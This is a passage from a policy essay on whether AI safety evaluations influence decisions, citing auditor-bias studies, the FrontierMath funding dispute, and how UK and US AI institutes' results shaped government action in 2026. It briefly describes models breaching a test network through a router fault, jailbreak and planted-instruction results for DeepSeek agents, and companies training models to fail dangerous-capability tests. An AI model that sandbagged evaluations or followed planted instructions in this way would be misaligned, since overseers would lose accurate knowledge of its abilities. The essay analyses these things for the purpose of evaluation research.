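It is also easy to count symbolic use as success. One way to avoid this is to compare what decision-makers do after different results:

*responsiveness* = P(action after an alarming result) − P(action after a reassuring result)

An agency that always issues a warning acts on every alarming result, but its responsiveness is zero because it would issue the warning whatever the evaluation found. The American cities adopted 30% of the messages that clearly worked and 25% of those that did not, so a clear success raised adoption by only five percentage points. Counting adoptions alone would have made the results seem much more influential.

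Responsiveness has limits too. It leaves out conceptual use, and a regulator that reacted strongly to badly measured results would score well on it. Measuring it also requires both alarming and reassuring results, and a series of increasingly capable models may not produce both.

### A trial for AI evaluations

A randomised trial could compare co-producing AI evaluations with giving decision-makers finished reports. *Consumer engagement in health care policy, research and services* reviews trials of involving people in health decisions. Researchers would first recruit regulators and companies willing to accept either arrangement, then assign each to one by lottery. Keen decision-makers would end up in both groups, so their keenness would no longer distort the comparison. The results would still apply only to decision-makers willing to join.

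The trial should separately randomise whether the decision-maker helps choose the question and threshold, and whether the decision-maker publicly commits, before the test, to a particular response if the model reaches the threshold. In one of the four resulting groups, evaluators would choose the question and threshold alone, but the decision-maker would still commit to a response. If that group did as well as the group with both joint design and a commitment, the commitment would matter more than who designed the test.

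The four groups should be the same in every other way. In each, evaluators would control the method and the test run, phone the decision-maker once to learn about the decision and its deadline, and deliver a short report on time. Otherwise, readers might credit joint design for the effects of better timing or clearer writing. The phone call would make the finished reports better than many real ones, but it would also make the comparison more useful, because a call takes far less work than joint design and threatens independence much less.

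To measure use, each decision-maker would write down and seal its plan for the model before the result arrived. Assessors who did not know the decision-maker's group would later compare the plan with dated records of its actions, such as delaying a release, changing a filter or issuing a warning. They would count a change of plan in the direction of the result as instrumental use. If the decision-maker kept its plan and quoted the result in support, they would look for signs of symbolic use, though a reassuring result can properly confirm a plan. Writing the plan might itself make decision-makers think harder about the evidence, but this would affect all four groups.

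The researchers could measure conceptual use by asking decision-makers, before and after they see the result, how likely it is that the model could cause a particular kind of harm. They should report process use separately, to avoid favouring joint design. A second team of evaluators should also repeat some of the tests to check the results, because acting more often on wrong results would not be an improvement.

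The biggest obstacle is the number of evaluations the trial would need. If involvement raised the rate of action from 30% to 60%, the trial would need about 42 evaluations with joint design and 42 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual standard of statistical significance. The second lottery could use the same 84 evaluations. If involvement raised the rate only to 40%, the trial would need about 356 in each group. Measuring a change in responsiveness would take roughly four times as many evaluations as measuring an equally large change in the rate of action, even if half the results were alarming.

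A small trial could easily mislead people. If decision-makers acted on six of ten jointly designed evaluations and three of ten finished reports, supporters of co-production might say it had doubled use, even though a gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance more than a third of the time if involvement had no effect.

There are also few decision-makers to recruit. The international network of government AI institutes has ten members, and Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety frameworks of only twelve companies. A trial could use the same agency repeatedly, with joint design for one model and a finished report for the next. But an official who has learned to ask which result would change a decision will probably ask it again next time, even if assigned a finished report. Keeping each agency or company in one arrangement throughout would be safer.

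That creates another statistical problem, because one organisation's decisions tend to resemble each other. Suppose twelve organisations each receive seven evaluations, and the correlation between decisions within an organisation is 0.3. The 84 evaluations would then provide only about as much information as 30 independent ones. Researchers would also need to analyse regulators and companies separately, because they have very different reasons to want a good result, which would shrink each sample further.

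Researchers could get more comparisons by running the lottery within each evaluation. For one new model, the lottery might assign cyberattacks to joint design and biological risks to the evaluators alone, with the reverse for another model. Researchers could then compare how the same decision-maker responds to each kind of finding. However, officials have limited time, and they might make time to follow up on the tests they helped design by neglecting the other topic. In the trial's results, this shift in attention would look like an increase in use.

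Researchers could also start with a larger group of decision-makers, such as hospitals choosing AI tools. A few hundred hospitals could provide enough decisions to detect even a modest effect, and researchers could check what each one bought. But the trial would reveal little about AI companies, which sell the tools rather than buy them.

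## Does working closely with decision-makers bias the findings?

Involving decision-makers in a test does little good if it makes them more willing to act on the results but also makes the results less accurate. The strongest evidence that an interested party can distort a measurement comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Researchers there could go back and take the same measurement again, which is seldom possible in AI.

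### Auditors whom the polluter hires

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's air and water, and sends a report to the state regulator.

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement for two years. They studied 473 plants in two industrial regions, and a lottery left about half under the old rules. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest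 to the rechecks earned more.

The colleges also rechecked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the rechecks found 59% of them over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Many auditors probably never took all the measurements, because factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000.

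The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The study's figures for all pollutants imply that auditors reported about 35 violations for every 100 that the rechecks found under the old rules, and about 86 under the new rules. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants that had not hired them. The improvement therefore came from better incentives rather than from more honest auditors.

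Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with nearly all of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Honest reports mostly changed behaviour where they were likely to have consequences. When the regulator's inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power over 70% of the time, but it did so less than 10% of the time for small violations.

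An AI company that picks and pays its own evaluator is in much the same position as a Gujarat factory under the old rules. Those rules included safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, the regulator could strike off dishonest ones, and a factory could not keep the same auditor for more than three years in a row. These safeguards did not stop most of the false reporting.

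AI evaluations also differ from Gujarat's pollution audits in important ways. A second team can check a pollution reading against a physical fact, whereas two AI evaluators might both miss a dangerous ability because neither tried hard enough to elicit it. AI evaluators often publish under their own names and have reputations to protect, while Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that distrusted the audits and barely reviewed them. The experiment is also weak evidence against involving regulators, because Gujarat's regulator helped design the new system and the measurements became more accurate.

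Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not tell which parts were responsible for the results. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the study did not randomise the pay separately. Rechecks look like the easiest part to apply to AI. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model, with the same tools and token budget. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation, and such a body could organise the rechecks.

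There is tentative evidence that rechecks help even when the company still chooses the evaluator. Auditors whose work had recently been rechecked also became more accurate at plants that still chose their own auditors. But Duflo and colleagues expected rechecks alone to be a weak incentive, because auditors known for leniency would still win business. Assigning evaluators at random would remove this reason to be lenient, but it requires many qualified evaluators. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked on these plants in the first year, and far fewer organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks.

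### Pressure to change the findings

Clients can also pressure an evaluator who has measured everything honestly to misreport the results. In *You Want Me to Do WHAT?*, Morris and Clark (2013) surveyed a random sample of more than 2,500 members of the American Evaluation Association. Of those who replied, 42% said a key stakeholder had pressed them to misrepresent findings, usually to make the results look better. Of this group, 70% had faced such pressure more than once. The evaluators thought the pressure had led to misrepresentation in 16% of episodes.

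Only 37% of the sample replied, and people who had faced pressure may have been more likely to do so. If none of the others had faced pressure, the true share would be about one in six. The 42% also counts evaluators who had ever faced pressure, so it doesn't measure how many evaluations involved it. The 16% could easily be too low, because people may not admit that they gave in to pressure, or even notice that they did.

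Surveys elsewhere found similar problems. *Don't tell me cause it hurts* (Pleger and Sager, 2016) found that about half of the Swiss evaluators who answered its survey had experienced pressure. Pressure was more common in evaluations that judged a programme's results than in those meant to improve the programme along the way. A test that decides whether a company can release a model is closer to the first kind. *Prone to Pressure* (Social Science Space, 2016) summarises surveys from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. In all four, pressure came most often from the person who hired the evaluator.

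When evaluators in the American and Swiss surveys were asked how to prevent pressure, their most common answer was to develop a fuller understanding of goals, purposes and roles. That would probably mean talking to the client more at the start, as supporters of co-production suggest, rather than keeping the client at a distance.

Some influence also improves an evaluation. *Don't you forget about me* (Schmidli, Pleger and Hadorn, 2022) defines influence as constructive when it corrects errors or helps evaluators understand the subject, and destructive when it distorts their interpretation. In a survey of American clients of evaluations, those with more experience and more knowledge of evaluation standards were more likely to exert constructive influence. Clients who were dissatisfied with an evaluation made more attempts at influence that could be destructive. The survey got only 62 usable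 responses from more than 55,000 emailed addresses, so this is only a hint. If it is right, a company's helpfulness while designing a test is a poor predictor of how it will behave after a bad result.

*Evaluation under contract* (2014), a British study by staff and students at the London School of Economics (the LSE GV314 Group), looked more closely at whether pressure succeeds. It surveyed just over 200 academics who had recently done research for government. About half said that officials had asked for changes affecting the interpretation of the findings or the weight given to them. Of the 89 who received such requests, 74% reached a compromise, 20% simply made the changes and 5% refused. One recalled officials emailing and phoning four or five times a day to get an analysis removed because it put the programme in a bad light. The analysis eventually disappeared from the executive summary.

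Yet these requests did not clearly produce more favourable reports. Of the academics who compromised, 52% wrote reports supporting the policy, compared with 46% of those who were not asked for changes. Of the 13 who simply made the changes, 15% did. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the research group concluded that academics mostly resisted the pressure.

That conclusion may be too generous. Officials have more reason to demand changes to a critical report than to a favorable one, so a report could be softened from damning to mildly critical and still count as unsupportive. The group also acknowledges that academics have an interest in appearing to resist pressure. A better test would compare first drafts with published versions. AI evaluators could allow this by depositing their drafts with a third party before the company sees them.

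### Who sets the question

The LSE GV314 Group found a much stronger pattern at the beginning of the research:

| Who set the research questions | Reports | Share that supported the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers alone | 43 | 23% |
| Government alone | 80 | 50% |
| Both together | 44 | 57% |

The gap between 50% and 57% could easily be chance, so there is no sign that setting the questions jointly prevented whatever made reports more favourable when the government set the questions itself. Some academics described how officials could make findings more favourable. One said that officials would not allow a comparison with a realistic control group, and another said that they changed the sample of case studies to favour people sympathetic to the policy.

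This is only a correlation, and it could arise without bias. A department may specify its questions precisely when it understands a programme well and has good reason to think it works, but leave them open when it is exploring a problem. A supportive report may also be correct. Still, this arrangement is closer to co-production than anything in Gujarat, because the decision-makers helped to design the research. The research evaluated their own policies, so they resemble an AI company having its own model tested more than a regulator testing somebody else's.

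Medical research shows a similar pattern on a much larger scale. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane review, analysed 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by who sponsored them. Industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results on whether a product worked and 34% more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. Their conclusions also matched their results less often.

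Yet on the usual checks for bias, such as whether patients and doctors knew who was getting which treatment, the industry studies did as well as the others or better, so those checks alone would not have revealed the problem. A company can get a favorable result from a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, or it can leave disappointing trials unpublished. It might also be good at choosing drugs that work before it pays for large trials, which would explain some of the gap without any bias.

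An AI company could similarly ask for a rigorous test of the wrong thing, such as a model without the tools that a real attacker would give it. The temptation may be even stronger in AI, because a drug trial's sponsor wants it to find a benefit, whereas an AI company wants a dangerous-capability evaluation to find nothing, and a half-hearted test can produce that result.

Researchers cannot yet repeat the medical comparison for AI, because evaluation reports rarely contain the necessary information. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined 20 reports on advanced AI models, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers or outside organisations. They scored each report from zero to two on whether it disclosed how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Seventeen scored zero, and none scored two.

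### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over a sponsor's influence in AI concerns FrontierMath, a test made up of difficult mathematics problems. Its makers kept the problems unpublished so that AI models could not learn the answers in advance. The research group Epoch AI announced the test in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI said its new model, o3, had solved just over 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025).

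The public learned that OpenAI had paid for the test only around the time of that announcement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see them and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who had paid. It asked before the November announcement and received permission only shortly before o3's unveiling. Even then, it did not mention OpenAI's access to the problems.

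A contractor complained online that mathematicians had written problems for FrontierMath without knowing about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised. Epoch AI admitted that the contract had not prevented it from telling the mathematicians that the sponsor was an AI company. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they started work, and to disclose both publicly.

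Nobody has shown that OpenAI's access inflated the score. Besiroglu said the company had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, Romer quotes Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed the score was legitimate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it before finishing its own evaluation. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the public version of o3, and it scored about 10%. This does not prove that the first score was inflated, because the model, the set of problems and the amount of computing power had all changed.

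OpenAI could have gained an advantage without training on the problems, by using them to choose between versions of its model. But picking the luckiest version would not explain a score of 25%. If 20 versions could each solve about 2% of 250 problems, the luckiest would typically score only about 4%. Training on the solutions could raise the score much more, and the 50 problems with hidden solutions should help to detect that. They would be less useful for detecting a small advantage, because a model that can solve 25% of such problems could easily score between 13% and 37% on 50 of them.

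The harm to trust is much clearer. Romer, an economist, wrote that many people found the jump to 25% "literally unbelievable", and the secrecy gave them a reason to suspect cheating. Earlier disclosure would have done OpenAI little harm and would have let readers consider the funding when judging the score.

FrontierMath measures an ability that companies want to advertise, so OpenAI had an interest in a high score. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a company usually wants a low score. If it owned the questions, it could train the model to refuse or fail those tasks without removing the underlying ability. Keeping the questions hidden from the company would therefore matter at least as much as it does for FrontierMath.

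### Money, questions and conclusions

Paying for an evaluation does not guarantee a favourable report. Government departments commissioned the research in the LSE survey, and more than half of the reports did not support the policy. In Gujarat, auditors were still paid under the new rules, but the factories they audited no longer chose them or controlled the money. The evidence is therefore against letting the party under test choose and pay the evaluator when nobody rechecks the work. It gives no comparable reason to worry about a regulator paying for tests of a company's model.

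An evaluator who refuses an AI company's money still depends on the company for access. Kalkar and colleagues point out that AI companies control the terms whether they hire evaluators or only invite them.

The LSE figures and the drug studies suggest that sponsors get more favorable findings by influencing which questions researchers study, but they do not show that the findings were false. An accurate answer to a narrow question is harmful mainly when readers mistake it for the answer to a broader one. Evaluators could reduce that risk by publishing the questions the company did not want them to investigate.

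Letting an interested party edit the conclusions is the hardest kind of influence to defend, although the evidence on how much such editing changes the conclusions is weak. Clients don't need that power to correct mistakes, because they can comment on a draft. Morris and Clark found that evaluators were least satisfied with the outcome of a dispute when somebody changed the report without their consent.

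### Weighing accuracy against use

A co-produced evaluation can miss more dangers than a distant one and still lead to action on more of them, if decision-makers act on more of its warnings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a distant evaluation detects 90% of real dangers and decision-makers act on 30% of its warnings. They then act on 27% of the dangers. If a co-produced evaluation detects 60% of the dangers and decision-makers act on 60% of its warnings, they act on 36%. The co-produced evaluation would still match the distant one if it detected only 45%.

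Under Gujarat's old system, auditors reported about 35% as many violations as the rechecks found, well below the break-even point of 45%. AI evaluators with reputations to protect would probably do better. But doubling the rate of action may not be enough when the party under test controls the evaluator.

The calculation also assumes that decision-makers are as willing to act on bad news as on good news. Suppose a company helps to test 100 models, of which 50 are dangerous. The evaluation flags 30 of the dangerous models and gives reassuring results for the other 70 models, including 20 dangerous ones. The company acts on 77% of the reassuring results, by releasing the model, but on only 20% of the warnings. It therefore acts on 60 of the 100 results, so a survey would record the same 60% rate of use as before. But the company has acted on warnings about only six of the 50 dangerous models,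 or 12%, and has released about 15 others because of falsely reassuring results.

A co-produced evaluation that detects 60% of dangers would beat the distant evaluation's 27% success rate only if decision-makers acted on more than 45% of its warnings. If they acted on fewer than 27%, it would do worse even if it detected every danger. People who receive a distant evaluation may also dislike bad news. If they acted on only 10% of its warnings, it would succeed in 9% of cases, slightly less than the co-produced evaluation's 12%.

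Evaluations also give false alarms, and decision-makers who act more often will act on more of those as well. Let *p* be the share of models that are dangerous, *d* the share of dangers that the evaluation detects, *f* the share of harmless models that set off a false alarm, and *u* the share of warnings that lead to action. If stopping a dangerous model brings a benefit *B* and holding back a harmless one costs *C*, the average value of testing a model is

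*u* × [*pdB* − (1 − *p*)*fC*]

The table applies this to 1,000 models, 100 of which are dangerous. The distant evaluation gives a false alarm for 10% of the harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Dangerous models stopped | Harmless models held back |
|---|---|---|
| Distant evaluation | 27 | 27 |
| Co-produced, with the same false-alarm rate | 36 | 54 |
| Co-produced, with half the false-alarm rate | 36 | 27 |
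| Co-produced, with the same false-alarm rate but action on only 20% of warnings | 12 | 18 |

If the false-alarm rate stays the same, co-production stops nine more dangerous models but also holds back 27 more harmless ones. This is worthwhile if the benefit of stopping a dangerous model is more than three times the harm of holding back a harmless one, which seems likely when the danger is a serious cyberattack or a biological weapon. If close contact with the company halves the false-alarm rate, co-production stops the nine extra dangerous models without holding back any more harmless ones.

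Working closely with decision-makers could plausibly bias the findings. An engineer at the company whose model is being tested might point out that the model broke into the test network only because the evaluators had left a password in a file. But the company could also explain away a real break-in, so the conversations that reduce false alarms may also lead the evaluation to miss real dangers.

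## How governments have used evaluations from their own AI institutes

Government AI institutes offer the closest thing to a real test of co-production, because they design evaluations near public officials who might act on them. They don't sell the models they test, so they have less reason than a company to play down a real security breach. But the public record is lopsided, because it includes warnings and speeches but not the plans a minister changes after reading a secret briefing. Governments also seldom announce that they have ignored a result.

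### AISI's place in the British government

AISI is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a regulator. It can tell ministers that a model is dangerous, but it cannot fine the model's developer or stop its release. In October 2026 it said it does not seek to impose requirements.

Ministers set AISI's broad direction. When they renamed it in February 2025, they announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave it the task of publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) want AISI to help build a British market in AI testing as well, which they accept would take a political decision to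 widen its mandate. AISI would find it hard to spend much effort on a danger outside its mandate, so the government influences which questions it asks, though this doesn't mean that ministers pick individual tests.

Security agencies contribute later in the process, to the evaluation method. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built Zero Energy, its hardest cyber test, with help from the American security company SpecterOps, and that the NCSC helped review the network's security architecture. The test imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate groups of Windows systems for corporate work, management and research. The models started with a network connection but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. Evaluators working alone might have defended the network in ways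 that real organisations don't. The NCSC's review probably made the test better, and may also have made the result more credible to the NCSC.

The review did not make the network fully realistic. The network had automated protection but no staff watching for intruders, its software updates dated from before September 2026, and it had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. The review also missed a misconfigured router, which let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI disclosed the fault. The NCSC was reviewing the overall architecture, so it may never have seen the router's settings, but review by an expert partner evidently does not replace the kind of independent recheck that caught Gujarat's auditors.

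AISI calls this arrangement consultation, which seems accurate. The NCSC gave advice and AISI ran the test, with no announced threshold at which the NCSC had to respond. The British record therefore provides some evidence about light involvement, but very little about joint design.

AISI also needs the companies' goodwill because it has no legal power to make them share their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could give it that power.

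### What British officials did with the results

The table sets out five decisions that a reader might credit to AISI's work.

| What the government did | AISI evidence behind it | Kind of use | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NCSC told organisations to reassess their cyber risks (December 2026) | The Zero Energy result | Instrumental and conceptual | Strong, though the NCSC might have issued a similar warning anyway |
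| Burnham warned that AI could outrun human control and set up a Cabinet committee (November 2026) | A letter from AISI's directors | Conceptual, partly symbolic | Strong for the warning, weak for the committee |
| Cyber-defence teams tried frontier models on government code (2026) | AISI's cyber evaluations | Conceptual | Weak to moderate |
| The Budget added £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence (2026) | No particular result | Unclear | None traced |
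| Ministers promised to pass a cyber security bill (2026) | No particular result | Unclear | None traced |

The NCSC published its warning on 1 December, the same day AISI published the Zero Energy result. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the agency calling the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". The NCSC advised IT teams to expose less to the internet and install security patches within hours. It could hardly have responded so fast without seeing the result in advance, but an advance copy of a finished report would have let it respond just as fast without co-production.

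The NCSC had already warned by 30 November that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical national infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Zero Energy gave the agency a much better example but may not have changed its message. The NCSC may also have known how the tests were going when it gave that earlier warning, in which case the result influenced both warnings. A separate question, and the most important one for safety, is whether any hospital or business patched its systems faster.

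An earlier result led to similar advice. In April, after Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended network, AISI itself urged organisations to keep up with security updates, control access and keep thorough logs (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*). But AISI and the NCSC had published joint advice on using AI for defence on 30 March, so at least some of the guidance came before the test.

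The Prime Minister's case is more dramatic and harder to interpret. On 29 November AISI's two directors sent Burnham a four-page letter, which AISI published the next day as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They wrote that companies' growing use of AI to build their next models had brought self-improvement without human involvement "a lot closer in recent months". They were highly uncertain, but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to control them. The next day Burnham read that conclusion to a parliamentary committee. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to seek a G20 agreement on AI safety in 2027.

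The letter clearly shaped what Burnham said. It is much less likely to have produced the Cabinet committee, since governments rarely create one overnight. Burnham also had other reasons to act. On the Saturday, the day before the letter's date, Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The week before, a cyberattack that Burnham thought AI had assisted had taken services offline at the work and pensions ministry. Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter on the afternoon of the announcement, which suggests that it was published partly to support a position the government had already taken. Publication at least let the public check what the directors had told the Prime Minister.

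The passages Burnham quoted give the directors' overall judgement rather than a score from any one test. There is no sign that Burnham helped design the tests behind them. If anything, the letter is evidence in favour of finished reports, because evaluators wrote four pages and a head of government quoted them to Parliament a day later.

The third case is a trial by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and AISI's parent department. The trial, in which AISI was a partner, tested whether frontier models could help defend government systems. Teams at a series of hackathons used the models to search the government's public code and found weaknesses in it, according to dig.watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications*. The government's own case study, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, cites AISI's evaluations to explain how quickly models'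 cyber abilities were improving. The officials involved therefore knew the results and took them seriously. They might still have run the trial without those results, because it was part of a wider plan to use new technology in cyber defence. Participants presumably learned things that no report would have taught them, as in process use, although they were trying out a tool rather than measuring a danger.

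No particular test seems to have prompted the funding or the bill. The £500 million covers AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, and adds to £200 million from an earlier spending review. Some of it could go to AISI, so the institute has an interest in ministers taking its warnings seriously. Leicht's worry about evaluators whose allies campaign for more evaluation therefore applies, in a milder form, to a public body, even one that takes no money from AI companies.

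The bill would toughen cyber security rules for essential services such as health and energy, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham's office presented it alongside the attack on the work and pensions ministry. That attack also led Burnham to order an urgent investigation and ask for a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. A real attack rather than a simulated one caused these decisions, and their cause is clearer than that of any decision in the table.

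### CAISI and the American agencies

AISI's American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, also dropped "safety" from its name when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that develops standards and does not regulate AI companies. CAISI is the industry's main government contact for testing. Its remit includes evaluating models' national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assessing foreign models.

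CAISI tests American companies' unreleased models under voluntary agreements, the first of which, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from 2024. In May 2026 the government added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated the first two, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June President Trump signed an executive order promising a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government 30 days before a wide release. The order ruled out turning this into a licensing regime. Later that month, OpenAI executives said the process did not exist yet, as *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* recounts. In August officials met companies to finalise a security review that would cover only closed models, which their developers tightly control. TechCentral.ie reported in *Trump admin to review ‘closed’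 AI models before release* (2026) that it was unclear whether or when the White House would publish the details.

The clearest attempt to involve American decision-makers in designing tests is the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the US AI Safety Institute set up in November 2024. Its first members came from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to develop new evaluation methods together and to carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

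As announced, the taskforce is much closer to co-production than the NCSC's consultation with AISI. The agencies share in choices about method, and several of them could act on the results. Homeland Security, for instance, could warn the operators of power stations. None of the agencies sells frontier models, so the taskforce avoids the worst conflict of interest, though the Defense Department buys AI systems and may not want to hear that one it relies on is unsafe. The announcement described the work that the agencies would share but no decisions that the results would trigger. Much of the work is also likely to be secret, which would hide both the taskforce's successes and its failures.

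The most forceful American decisions of 2026 came from the White House. In June, two of its offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to only a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) says the government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). About two weeks earlier, an export control order had led Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. By July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers (Constantin, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, 2026).

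Dangerous-capability evaluations should inform decisions to restrict a model because of what it can do. If a CAISI result prompted the June request, it would be the strongest example of instrumental use in either country, but the evidence doesn't show that one did. Gold's source said that OpenAI and the administration both considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos, a comparison that could have come from government tests, OpenAI's own tests or both.

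Without a published threshold, outsiders also cannot judge whether the request was proportionate. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family, later failed Zero Energy at every attempt, but this does not prove that the White House overreacted. A model that cannot get into a well-defended network may still be able to break into a hospital that runs old software, and the government never said publicly which of these abilities would justify holding a model back.

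### The DeepSeek evaluation

In September 2025 CAISI published *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, which compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so CAISI could run them on its own servers without asking permission.

CAISI found that when testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

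There are good reasons to suspect the evaluation had a political aim. In its AI Action Plan that summer, the White House had told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, including for agreement with Communist Party talking points. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Some Commerce Department bureaus had reportedly barred DeepSeek from staff devices in March, six months before the results came out. To the extent that the department used the evaluation to defend that ban, the use was symbolic.

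But a political motive doesn't make the measurements wrong. Researchers at Cisco, an American technology company, had reported in January 2025 that an earlier DeepSeek model failed to block any of the 50 harmful prompts they tried. Anyone who doubted CAISI's figures could download the models and repeat the tests, which is rarely possible with closed models. A government also has an ordinary reason to find out whether software its citizens are adopting is easy to hijack.

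The government probably had the most influence over the choice of questions, as in the LSE survey of government research. CAISI measured agreement with one government's narratives. Testing both sets of models on misleading claims favoured by several governments, including the American one, would have been more informative and much harder to dismiss. CAISI was fully independent of the company under test but not of the government that wanted the answer. A government promoting its own country's AI industry has a stake in whether a foreign competitor passes.

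### The White House's request to withhold models from AISI

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give new models to AISI until American agencies had tested them. Until then, the main threat to AISI's access had seemed to come from the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request covered the models introduced that week, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which were introduced on 22 September.

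The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, "because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, which appears to conflict with AISI's record of testing American models before their release. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

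Anthropic had apparently begun to hold models back by then. It had released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations and had not given it to AISI, but said it was working with the US government to widen access to partners abroad. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. Both companies declined to comment on the request.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access to their models (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately confirmed this. But on 1 December AISI published results for two OpenAI models that it had tested with their cyber safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers do not get this access, so at least one company was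 cooperating closely again.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI may have gone without some models for longer, since Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report appeared. Even 17 days is a substantial delay, because it is more than a quarter of the time Kalkar and colleagues estimate between model releases. AISI could have tested a publicly released model through the ordinary service during the interruption, but the public version's safeguards would have limited what it could learn about the underlying model.

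The White House's security argument has some force. A model that can find unknown weaknesses in government networks is dangerous if stolen or misused, and each additional organisation with access makes that more likely. But AISI is part of an allied government, and it had assessed a Chinese model together with CAISI only two months earlier. It was also one of the few bodies that could have noticed if American agencies had missed a danger, or played one down to help an American company. While AISI waited, only one government could say what the models were capable of.

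The episode complicates the usual advice on independence, because even with public funding, AISI needs a company's consent and its home government's tolerance. A British law could require companies to give access as a condition of selling models in Britain. It would do much less about a foreign government's objections, because an American company under an American export control order would probably obey the order and stay out of the British market.

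This dependence could also make AISI more cautious about what it publishes, because an institute that has just lost and regained access has a reason not to annoy Washington. There is no evidence that AISI has softened any findings since. Its alarming December report is some evidence against it, though Leicht would point out that an alarming result about hacking also advertises how powerful OpenAI's models are.

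### The international network

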